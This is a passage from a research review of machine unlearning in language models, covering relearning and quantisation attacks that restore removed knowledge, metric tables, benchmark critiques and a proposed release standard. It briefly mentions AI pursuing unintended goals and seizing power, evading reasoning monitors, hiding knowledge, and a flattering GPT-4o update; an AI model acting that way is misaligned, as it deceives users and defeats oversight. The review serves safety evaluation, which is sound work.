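Adding suppression to filtering raised the required training about twentyfold. The ratio is uncertain because the filtered model needed so few steps. It would be about 25 if that model had needed two steps, and about 17 if it had needed three. The comparison doesn't show how well RMU removes medical knowledge from a model that has it, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose pretraining data had already been filtered.

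In absolute terms all these amounts are tiny. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.6 billion tokens for the largest model, so suppression held out for

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%

of the pretraining tokens. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1.03 billion. As a share of pretraining, however, the amount needed to undo suppression went from 0.017% in the smallest model to 0.010% in the largest. The growing ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't show that resistance keeps up with the scale of training. Glarou and Jaggi also used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so the sizes aren't perfectly comparable.

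### Why filtering looks weak here and strong in Deep Ignorance

Filtering alone lasted two or three steps of retraining in this experiment, while O'Brien and colleagues found that it withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Most of the apparent conflict probably comes from different criteria for when the knowledge counts as recovered.

Glarou and Jaggi stopped fine-tuning when a model predicted PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on this text was only 0.21 higher than that target. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the filtered model gave the correct next token, on average, about four-fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary English or stock scientific phrases, so a model can close a gap this small by learning how such papers are written.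 The unfiltered model had no training on PubMed, so the target doesn't reflect any adaptation to that style. The suppressed model started much further away, with a loss 8.04 above the target.

Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical questions support this explanation. In models with 521 million parameters, they measured how much less probable the correct answers were than in the unfiltered model, expressed as a gap in loss. The filtered model's gap was 1.37 before fine-tuning and 1.54 when it reached the target loss on PubMed text. It had caught up at predicting medical papers without getting any better at answering medical questions. The suppressed model improved much more, with its gap falling from 5.33 to 2.32, but it was still further behind than the filtered model.

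O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on WMDP-style questions, which depends on knowing particular facts. A model can learn the style of virology papers without knowing those facts. Glarou and Jaggi had good reason to use loss instead, since models as small as theirs often score near chance on multiple-choice tests.

The removed subjects differ too. Medicine is broad and overlaps with much of the biology that remained in the data. Deep Ignorance targeted a narrower area of biology whose details appear in few documents, so a filtered model would have less related knowledge to build on. Its models were also larger, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. The effect of the size difference is hard to predict, because a larger model may learn faster from new text but also has more to learn before it matches its unfiltered counterpart. Measuring both loss and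 question accuracy on the Deep Ignorance models, after the same fine-tuning, would show how much the result depends on the measure used to judge recovery.

A statement that a model resists a given number of tokens therefore means little unless it says what the model had regained by then.

### Probes of internal activations

Relearning tests need many training runs, so a test based on a model's activations would take much less compute. Linear probes are the usual choice, but Deeb and Roger note that these probes have low accuracy on RMU models that people can still jailbreak.

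Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test that looks for a pattern across many questions. For each question *q* about a subject, they write a version *q*′ that leaves out what identifies the subject, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δ(*q*) = *h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*′),

where *h* is the model's average activation at a chosen layer. If the model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions, and if it doesn't, they should scatter. Across ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all nine of their measures separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors.

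One weakness of that comparison is that the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions concern several unrelated people, so the TOFU activations might scatter more even in a model that knew about all of them. Hubble allows a better check, since one could ask the same questions about the same invented people in a model that learned their biographies and in one that didn't. Peleg and colleagues argue that there is no true oracle for a model's knowledge because controlled pretraining costs too much, but Hubble and Deep Ignorance now provide something close to one for a few subjects.

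Peleg and colleagues also tested whether scattering predicts how much knowledge someone can recover after unlearning. Attacks that put examples in the prompt recovered less from models with more scattered activations, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 across some 45 unlearned models. With other kinds of attack, the relationship could reverse, so no single measure of the activations can serve as a general score for resistance. RMU makes interpretation harder still, because its scrambled activations could make a model appear to lack knowledge it still has.

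Comparing the unlearned model's activations with those of a retrained model gives a clearer standard. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends checking whether unlearning changed the activations in the way retraining would, and whether any remaining difference is random or structured. A structured difference would be a reason to run a relearning test. A small random difference would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the weights hold none of the removed knowledge.

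### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and people do it routinely to run models on smaller machines. It can also undo unlearning. An algorithm may move each weight only slightly, and rounding can send the weight back to where the original would have gone. If neighbouring rounded values are a distance *s* apart and unlearning moved a weight by a smaller distance *d*, then the old and new weights round to the same value with a probability of about

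1 − *d*/*s*.

When *d* is a tenth of *s*, about nine weights in ten end up as if unlearning had never changed them. Quantisation is a quick test, and because it involves no training, any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that quantising models after unlearning brought back almost none of the private details they had been made to forget, although the paper cites earlier work in which quantisation partly restored forgotten knowledge. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and taught these details to a model with 6,400 questions and answers. They then used several algorithms to make it unlearn some of the details.

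After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when Hu and colleagues looked at the scores it gave to letters and digits, they found that the correct character often had the lowest score, which let them recover up to 97% of the postcodes. A model that had never seen a postcode would put the correct digit last only about one time in ten, so the unlearned model was still storing the postcodes as answers to avoid.

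## Checking the metrics and reporting a result

The model in the postcode experiment answered with nonsense but still held the postcodes, so a test that only counted correct answers would have wrongly classed them as forgotten. This kind of mistake is easy to miss because researchers usually don't know what an unlearned model still contains. To find out how often a metric is wrong, they have to try it on models where they already know whether the information remains.

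### Sixty models with known contents

Dorna and colleagues checked twelve metrics this way. They used TOFU's largest task, which covers 20 invented authors and 400 questions, and trained 30 copies of Llama-3.2-1B with the facts about those authors and 30 without.

The two groups had to differ in whether they had learned the facts, but in little else. Some informed models learned the facts from paraphrased answers and others from long biographies, because if all of them had learned from the original question-answer pairs, a metric could have separated the groups by exact wording alone. Some uninformed models were trained on the same questions with wrong answers, and others on biographies of real celebrities. Each group combined three kinds of training data with five learning rates and two stopping points.

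A metric is faithful if it gives informed models higher scores than uninformed ones. Dorna and colleagues measure this with the area under the ROC curve, which equals a simple probability. Pick one model at random from each group, and write *m* for the metric's score. Then

faithfulness = *P*(*m*(informed) > *m*(uninformed)),

with ties counting as half. A useless metric gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

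The informed models had never undergone unlearning, however, and an algorithm might hide facts in a way that none of them does. Dorna and colleagues therefore also measured robustness, using about 400 models unlearned with eight algorithms. For each metric they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their usefulness and that the metric classed as having forgotten the authors. Then they trained these models on the forget set for one epoch and compared them with a reference model given the same training:

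*R* = min(1, rise in the reference model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score).

If the reference model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, *R* is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model still held some of the facts when it passed the metric.

They also stored the weights at 4-bit precision, which teaches a model nothing, so the score shouldn't rise at all:

*Q* = min(1, score before / score after).

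(The published formula has this ratio upside down, but the explanation that goes with it fits only this version.)

Dorna and colleagues combine the results with harmonic means. The harmonic mean of *n* numbers is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it is low if any one of them is low. A metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust but uninformative, and the harmonic mean stops it from getting a good overall score.

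### What the twelve metrics scored

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
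| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, using paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | Membership inference | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap after a prompt that pushes for an answer | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
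| MinK | Membership inference | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | Membership inference | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| MinK++ | Membership inference | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

ROUGE, one of the most common metrics in unlearning papers, did poorly except on quantisation, where it scored 0.93. Its faithfulness score of 0.79 means that it put about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so a model's answer can share much of the correct answer's wording and still get the fact wrong. ROUGE's relearning score of 0.48 means that many models that passed on ROUGE relearned the facts much faster than the reference model did.

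Extraction strength came first. If *y* is the correct answer and *k* is the smallest number of its opening tokens from which the model can complete the rest exactly, then

*ES* = 1 − *k*/|*y*|.

A model that can finish a 20-token answer from its first five tokens scores 0.75. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but had one of the lowest relearning scores. Dorna and colleagues redefined it so that a higher value means more knowledge. They didn't test forget quality, the p-value that TOFU derives from the truth ratio. The four membership inference tests separated informed from uninformed models fairly well, but quantisation often changed their results, which is a reason not to base a privacy claim on them alone.

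Small differences in the table mean little. With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness score near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the true uncertainty is larger because the two stopping points come from the same training run. The robustness scores are also hard to compare, because each metric was tested only on the models that had passed it. These scores also depend on the algorithms, because if all eight had really removed the facts, a metric could have looked robust without being able to detect hidden knowledge.

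### How far one small model can speak for others

All of these results come from a 1-billion-parameter model that learned its facts in fine-tuning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the test to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, but it uses the same task and model size, so it adds little evidence that the results hold for other tasks or model sizes.

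*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies a similar test to 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. MinK++ again had the lowest overall score. But the membership inference tests did worse on relearning than on quantisation, whereas three of the four had done slightly better on relearning in the 1B model. The general warning about these tests therefore seems to apply to both models, but their particular weaknesses may differ from one model to another.

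Of the metrics, extraction strength is the least likely to work as well on hazardous knowledge. It depends on one fixed wording of the answer, which suits facts that a model memorized from a few thousand question-answer pairs. But a model could explain a laboratory technique correctly in many ways without reproducing any fixed wording. Deep Ignorance's filtered and unfiltered models could be used to check this directly, though there are far fewer than 30 of each. Dorna and colleagues also say that their findings need to be extended to other set-ups, and that a good metric may need more than faithfulness and robustness.

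A researcher who can't train dozens of models can still check the scoring. Khan and colleagues tried a lenient rule that marked an answer correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the answer options, their starting model scored 87% on MMBench. It scored 84% when they marked the same answers against a wrong letter, so the rule barely separated right letters from wrong ones and couldn't measure forgetting. On the models they had trained, a version of this rule shrank the gap between the original and the reference from 18 points to 4, which would have made it seem that the original had hardly memorized anything.

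Khan and colleagues also put two realistic coding errors into the training that comes before unlearning. With correct code, accuracy on the forget questions rose by 31 points more than accuracy on other questions. Training for only one epoch reduced this difference to 2 points, and calculating the loss over the whole prompt, not just the answer, reduced it to −4. Both runs finished normally. An unlearning algorithm tested on either model would have had almost nothing to remove and could have looked successful. They therefore go ahead with unlearning only if the original model scores at least 15 points higher than the reference on the forget set, which is about three standard errors with 100 questions.

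### Ranking eight algorithms

Even with well-tested metrics, a researcher has to decide how to combine them. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight algorithms on the same TOFU task using ten metrics in three groups. The forgetting score combines the four knowledge metrics that had the best overall scores, inverted so that less knowledge scores higher. The privacy score measures how closely a model's results on the four membership inference tests match the reference model's. The usefulness score combines TOFU's own measure with a check for gibberish. The last two columns give the harmonic means of these scores with and without privacy.

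| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", plain training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
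| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first when all three groups are counted, but its lead over RMU is only 0.01, too small to establish an order without repeated runs. Its forgetting score is almost the same as the reference model's, which is better evidence in its favour than its rank.

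Without the privacy score, GradDiff moves from last to first and SimNPO drops to sixth. The reference model's two remaining scores have a harmonic mean of 0.47 (the published table repeats 0.58), which puts the model below six of the eight algorithms. A ranking of unlearned models shouldn't place most of them above the model they are supposed to match. This one does because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model does worse, even when the model is already doing worse than one that never learned about the authors. In the first ranking, only the privacy score penalises this. Scoring forgetting by its distance from the reference would fix the problem more directly.

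GradDiff's last place may also reflect the way its settings were chosen as much as the algorithm. The search for settings left out privacy, so it favoured settings that forgot too much, which the final ranking then penalised. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that different ranking methods give very different orders. They say it is still unsettled which ranking method is best, and which metrics belong in tuning and which in the final evaluation.

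### The case against the benchmarks

A more basic objection is that models can too easily pass the tests without unlearning. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call benchmarks for language-model unlearning "weak measures of progress" and at worst misleading. Of the 72 papers from 2024 they reviewed, 82% tested models on separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP appeared in 31% of the papers. The developers of both benchmarks had warned against overinterpreting the results, but most papers that used them didn't repeat the warnings.

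Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the tests, of the kind an ordinary user might make by accident. They joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to forget and the other about an author to keep. The reference model made up an answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set prompts and then corrupts them, answered both correctly in their example, including the one it was supposed to block. Across the test, the refusal-trained model and ECO did much worse on the retained question than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent's score hardly changed, but it was lower to begin with.

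For WMDP, researchers replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". This should make a question slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally improve. After RMU, the same change lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points across MMLU, to near chance. So RMU had probably taught the model to react to words associated with the target, even when they had nothing to do with the question. The general fragility of language model tests, a common reply to such findings, doesn't explain this drop, because the change did harm only after unlearning.

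In their other experiments, they exploit features of the tests. Nearly every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name, so a filter that searches for the names of the forgotten authors blocks at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the others. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on a quirk in the evaluation software, which starts each prompt by naming the topic. The word "college" appeared in many retain topics but no forget topics. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. They also trained their own classifier on WMDP's forget-set texts, but it was no better than guessing on the test questions. When they trained it on half of the test questions instead, it lowered the biology score on the other half to 31.7%, about the same as RMU.

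For open-weight models, the swapped-option experiment is the most worrying of these results, because RMU changes the weights, so the damage would affect anyone who used the model. The filters matter less for these models because downloaded weights don't include them.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism. Dorna and colleagues list it among the limits of their own work and plan to add tests like these to their library. Diamant and colleagues cite it as a reason for WMDP++, though they ask harmless questions separately instead of pairing them with hazardous ones. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that few studies have looked for ways common metrics fail, and prefers language models as judges. But judges need checking too, since the one in Gupta and colleagues' study counted a wrong answer about an author's parents as a recovered fact.

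Thaker and colleagues recommend holding back some questions in formats that developers haven't seen, and stating a threat model: what kinds of questions an attacker may ask, how many, and whether the attacker can download or train the weights. Both steps take little effort and would rule out most of the shortcuts they found. They also advise concentrating on facts learned in fine-tuning. This makes a reference model practical to train, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

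They would also reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call the removal of a general subject "censorship" or "alignment". That would make claims clearer, but someone releasing a model would still need to know whether a dangerous capability was gone.

### One model, two winners

The WMDP++ results for Zephyr-7B in biology show how much the method of combining scores can matter. Both scores here are shares of above-chance accuracy, with chance at 25%. Let *a* be accuracy on the WMDP questions after unlearning and *b* accuracy on the harmless boundary questions. The original model scored 65.9% and 98%, so

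forgetting = (65.9 − *a*)/(65.9 − 25), retention = (*b* − 25)/(98 − 25).

RMU has *a* = 31.7 and *b* = 47, which gives 0.84 for forgetting and 0.30 for retention. SimNPO has 45.6 and 67, which gives 0.50 and 0.58.

| Algorithm | Forgetting | Retention | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| OrthoGrad | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
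| NPO | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| ELM | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

RMU ranks first by the arithmetic mean, and SimNPO ranks first by the harmonic mean. Many researchers prefer the harmonic mean because of cases like NPO, which lost almost all of its boundary knowledge. NPO's arithmetic mean is still close to SimNPO's, but its harmonic mean is nearly zero. Using the harmonic mean is also a choice, though, because it gives more weight to a model's weaker score.

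Other reasonable choices also change the result. In a weighted arithmetic mean, RMU and SimNPO tie when forgetting has a weight of about 0.44, so reducing that weight slightly from 0.5 is enough to change the winner. Replacing the direct WMDP score with the worst case under attack lowers RMU's forgetting score to 0.72 and leaves SimNPO's at 0.50, which makes SimNPO the winner on both means. Replacing the boundary questions with MMLU raises RMU's retention to 0.97 and SimNPO's to 0.66, and RMU wins easily on both.

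The 100 boundary questions are too few to show which of the two models ranks higher on either mean. The arithmetic means differ by 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.05, and the harmonic means differ by 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.08. These standard errors treat the two models' errors as independent and ignore variation between unlearning runs.

More importantly, neither average shows that SimNPO left half of the hazardous knowledge accessible through direct questions, or that RMU destroyed 70% of the closely related harmless knowledge. A developer might reject both models for those reasons, regardless of their averages. Setting minimum standards for each score before the experiment would be more useful than picking an overall winner. Both averages also treat chance accuracy on WMDP and no boundary loss as the ideal, but a reference model might not match that ideal.

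*Learning What to Forget* (2026) argues that no single score can capture forgetting, robustness and usefulness, and reports several metrics. It still ranks algorithms by three summary scores, each measured relative to the original model. Using the original as the baseline makes different models easier to compare, but doesn't show how close a model is to one that never learned the target. Khan and colleagues accept combined scores if researchers also report the components, the weights, and how much the result depends on them.

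### A reporting sheet

The sheet below lists what a reader needs to judge or repeat a result. The last column gives the entries for RMU on Zephyr-7B, based on the biology results from WMDP++ and other researchers' reports on the same published model.

| Item | What to report | RMU on Zephyr-7B, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact weights, and the versions of the benchmark and test software | Zephyr-7B Beta, with the RMU weights published alongside WMDP |
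| Target | The subject, the forget set and the number of test questions | Hazardous biology; research papers; 1,273 questions |
| Threat model | What an attacker can ask, see and change | Hostile prompts, some written with access to the weights; no further training |
| Reference | How it was made, and its score on every test | None |
| Retain data | The texts used during unlearning | General Wikipedia text |
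| Tuning budget | Number of trials, and the rules for stopping and choosing | No new tuning; Diamant and colleagues used the published weights |
| Direct score | Accuracy before and after, with the question format | 65.9% → 31.7% |
| Worst-case score | The highest accuracy under any prompt or attack, and which one produced it | 36.4%, from GCG |
| Boundary loss | Accuracy before and after on harmless questions near the target | 98% → 47% |
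| Relearning curve | Scores at regular intervals during further training, beside the reference's | No curve in WMDP++; Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Seeds | Number of separate unlearning runs, with the spread and the worst result | One model |
| Intervals | Margin of error for each score | About ±2.6 points on the direct score and ±10 on the boundary score |

The versions of the test software and question set matter even when two groups test the same weights. Li and colleagues reported 63.7% for Zephyr-7B before unlearning and 31.2% after RMU, while WMDP++ reported 65.9% and 31.7%. Differences of this size could come from either source, and they are large enough to reverse a close ranking.

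The sheet should also include the original model's scores on every test, as a baseline, and results at several strengths of unlearning. Khan and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could reverse the ranking of their algorithms, so a result from a single setting may reflect that setting more than the algorithm.

A confidence interval based on the number of questions shows how much a score might change with other questions of the same kind. Only repeated runs with different seeds show how much it might change if someone ran the algorithm again. Several runs at one setting aren't independent evidence about the algorithm in general, so Khan and colleagues treated their 54 unlearned models for most combinations of model and benchmark as 18 groups of three, with each group sharing an algorithm and a learning rate. If researchers publish the model's answer to every question from every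 run, readers can calculate the intervals themselves and compare two algorithms question by question, which usually takes fewer questions to reveal a real difference.

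## From a benchmark score to a standard for removing hazardous knowledge

A complete report of an unlearning experiment lets other researchers judge the result. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to know whether the result is good enough, and a benchmark score alone cannot settle that. Some researchers hope to settle it with a standard under which developers would remove specified hazardous knowledge before release and use an agreed test to show that they had done so.

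### The hope and who holds it

In the Center for AI Safety's announcement of WMDP, Li and colleagues present unlearning as a way to remove hazardous knowledge from a model "altogether" instead of training the model to refuse. Their paper describes three uses. A developer could apply unlearning to a pretrained model before release, so that models built on it don't inherit the knowledge. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could run unlearning afterwards, in case a customer had put the knowledge back. Unlearning could also protect against jailbreaks, because the model would no longer have hazardous knowledge to extract.

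Li and colleagues would combine unlearning with structured access. A company would serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, after checking who they are and what they intend to do. Li and colleagues also hope that their WMDP benchmark will inform official guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They suggest that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could then get a fuller evaluation, for example by biosecurity experts. They warn that relying on WMDP alone may create "a false sense of model safety", and they don't propose using a low score to certify a model as safe.

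In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) worries about human misuse too, but also about an AI that pursues goals its developers never intended and tries to take power. He would like developers to train a capable model and then make versions of it that lack particular knowledge.

| Knowledge to remove | Could an AI work it out again? | Who would still need it |
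|---|---|---|
| Biology, especially virology | Very hard | No exception given |
| Most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the company | Very hard | No exception given |
| How an AI with unintended goals could gain power | Probably, with enough thinking time | AIs that help researchers prevent this |
| Known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks | Probably, with enough thinking time | AIs that work on defences |

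An AI that knew no biology would find it hard to threaten anyone with a bioweapon. For the last two rows, Roger expects removal to help as long as developers do at least basic monitoring of the AI's written reasoning. An AI that had to reinvent a strategy would probably do so in writing, where a monitor could notice it. Nobody can enforce that monitoring on a downloaded model, so the last two rows apply less well to open-weight models than the first two do.

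Roger doesn't think this is possible yet. He describes current unlearning as much closer to refusal training than to removal. He is more hopeful about the retraining test he and Deeb developed, which he expects to work fairly well even on a model that deliberately hides what it knows.

### A defined hazard

A benchmark only needs questions that separate good algorithms from bad ones, but a standard has to define the knowledge a developer must remove, precisely enough that two testers would agree on whether it covers a given piece of knowledge.

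Barez and colleagues rank the possible targets by difficulty. The influence of particular training examples is the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents. Knowledge whose danger depends on who is using it is harder, and so are capabilities that arise when a model combines several harmless skills. Most hazardous knowledge is among the harder targets. Bogen and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to turn an aim like removing "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a definite task for an algorithm.

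This difficulty doesn't rule out a standard. Governments already draw rough lines of this kind in export controls and lists of dangerous pathogens. WMDP is a reasonable first draft for biology, but it doesn't state the outcome to prevent, such as a model enabling someone with an undergraduate degree to complete a task that they couldn't complete otherwise. If it did, testers could treat multiple-choice scores as evidence about the hazard rather than as its definition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP and its questions don't test whether a model would give someone the information in a helpful and timely way during an attack.

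Barez and colleagues expect that any definition will need several revisions as people discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where developers often have to rewrite a reward after an AI finds an unintended way to earn it.

### A threat model

The threat model has to cover what an attacker can do with the model and how much money and effort it would take. Li and colleagues mainly considered an attacker who can only send prompts or fine-tune through a company's interface, but open weights allow much more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems with the safety of open-weight models. Researchers have mostly tested such models by fine-tuning them, but people can also delete some of the weights, merge the model with another, store it at lower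 precision or train a second model to copy it. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has tried these other methods as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A standard for open weights can therefore certify only that restoring the knowledge would take at least a certain amount of effort. The number of training steps is a poor measure of that effort. Thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues, and it is unclear how hard it is to get suitable training data.

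A standard should probably give more weight to the data needed to restore the knowledge than to the compute. Someone who trains a model on hundreds of papers about a hazardous subject already has the papers, so the model mainly makes them easier to use. But if training on harmless text restores the knowledge, no hazardous material is needed. A standard could reasonably tolerate some recovery after training on the hazardous subject but almost none after training on unrelated text. Current test-beds include both kinds of training, but few studies report them side by side.

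### A pass mark

Most published experiments compare algorithms with one another, so an algorithm can rank first even if it leaves most of the knowledge in place. A standard needs a fixed limit on the unlearned model's score, and the natural choice is the score of a reference model that never learned the subject, plus a small allowance *δ*.

TOFU's forget quality puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since a model can pass because the test has too few questions to detect a difference. The developer should instead have to show that any difference is small. Give both models the same further training, let *d* be the unlearned model's accuracy minus the reference model's, and let SE be the standard error of *d*. The model passes only if

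*d* + 1.645 · SE < *δ*,

which means that the tester can be about 95% confident that the true difference is below the allowance. If both models score near 30% on *n* questions, and their answers are independent, then

SE = √(2 · 0.3 · 0.7/*n*).

*δ* must be at least 2.49 · SE for a model that truly matches the reference to have an 80% chance of passing. With the 1,273 public biology questions in WMDP, that minimum is about 4.5 percentage points, a useful limit. With the 122 questions that Li and colleagues kept private, it is nearly 15 points, so a model could pass even if it had retained much of the hazardous knowledge. Comparing the two models question by question would help if they tend to miss the same questions, but a private test would still need many more than 122 questions.

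The calculation also treats the reference model as fixed, although another training run would give a slightly different one. It doesn't establish how large a difference is dangerous, either. Experts would have to estimate how much a given rise in accuracy helps an attacker, and current test-beds provide little evidence on this. A second pass mark, for harmless knowledge close to the hazard, would stop developers from passing by damaging the model.

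### Secret questions and an independent tester

Once models must meet a standard before release, developers will have good reason to train for the test. Secret questions make this harder, but only if the tester limits how often each developer can take the test. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model that all answer at random, and keeps the one that scores lowest. On 122 four-option questions, that version would score about seven percentage points below the average by luck alone. Testers should therefore decide in advance which version counts, or draw new questions for each attempt.

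WMDP's private questions show that experts can write such a test, but anyone holding a larger set would have to keep it from attackers as well as developers. TOFU's questions are all public, so anyone can train on them.

Outside testing is important because developers often overestimate their own defences. Casper and colleagues say that developers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have generally broken the best methods within several hundred steps. Examples and steps aren't directly comparable, but Qi and colleagues' retests of RepNoise and TAR on particular models also found the defences weaker than their developers had reported. Developers can overestimate a defence without being dishonest, because they have less reason than an outsider to spend weeks looking for the learning rate that breaks it.

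Published weights make outside testing easy, but by then a failed test can't stop the release. To test earlier, outside testers need the unreleased weights and permission to train them. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently offer legal protection for good-faith safety research, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in its way.

The tester would also depend on the developer for the reference model, because few outside groups could afford to pretrain one. A developer could make the standard easier to meet by supplying a reference model that had been trained on some of the hazardous material. The tester should therefore check the reference model too, including its training data.

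### When to test again

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI replaced it with the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone finds a way to restore hazardous knowledge to a certified open-weight model, the tester can withdraw the certificate, but people will still have their copies of the model.

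The pass mark should therefore leave a margin for better attacks in the future, and the certificate should give its date and list the attacks the tester tried. Releasing a model in stages would also help. Casper and colleagues discuss giving access to a small group first, or keeping part of the model on the developer's servers, so that the developer can look for problems before releasing the full weights, which can't be undone. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld part, though, and researchers don't yet know how hard this would be for large models.

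New versions of a model need their own tests, because further training or lower precision can bring removed knowledge back. Testers can manage this for the original developer's releases, but people upload thousands of altered models, too many for any tester to examine. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from a model's weights which model it came from. These could help testers find popular descendants of a certified model, but they are still too slow to cover a whole platform and don't yet work well on models made by merging several others.

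Retesting may also show that the developer has to remove more. Barez and colleagues warn that each round of unlearning tends to damage a model, so the damage accumulates. A developer who has the resources may do better to go back to the original weights and remove everything in one run than to add a new round each time.

Current test-beds help little with any of this. Dahlgren and Muhamed's software makes it easy to repeat the same fine-tuning test on a new model, but the test-beds have no rules for how long a result stays valid or what should trigger another test.

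### Public questions as both alarm and target

The best-known objection is that scores on public questions about neighbouring knowledge may not reflect how much hazardous knowledge a model has, especially after developers have trained against those questions. Li and colleagues found that scores on their private and public questions agreed, but this doesn't show that they would still agree after developers had spent years trying to pass.

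Their two proposals for WMDP, as a trigger for expert evaluation and as an unlearning target, also conflict. A high score is a sensible reason to call in biosecurity experts for a fuller evaluation if nobody has tried to lower it. But a developer who uses WMDP as an unlearning target may push the score below the threshold while much of the knowledge remains, and the model would then not get the evaluation it needs. A standard could fix this by requiring the fuller evaluation for every unlearned model, whatever its score, or by basing the decision on the score before unlearning.

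Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended. The model couldn't answer these from memory, so they would test whether it understands the subject or has only memorised parts of it. This would be especially useful for unlearning, because a model that had lost the individual facts in WMDP but could still reason about virology would probably do well on the new questions. However, someone would have to keep writing new questions and check that the original model can answer enough of them for a lower score after unlearning to be meaningful.

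### Useful knowledge close to the hazard

Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, and the WMDP++ results show heavy losses of harmless biology. Li and colleagues found that the size of the loss depends on the subject. They used the early version of RMU to remove three ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B and measured accuracy on a neighbouring subject that the model should have kept. The figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of the neighbour's above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

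| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Neighbour to keep | Accuracy on it | All of MMLU | Neighbour's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
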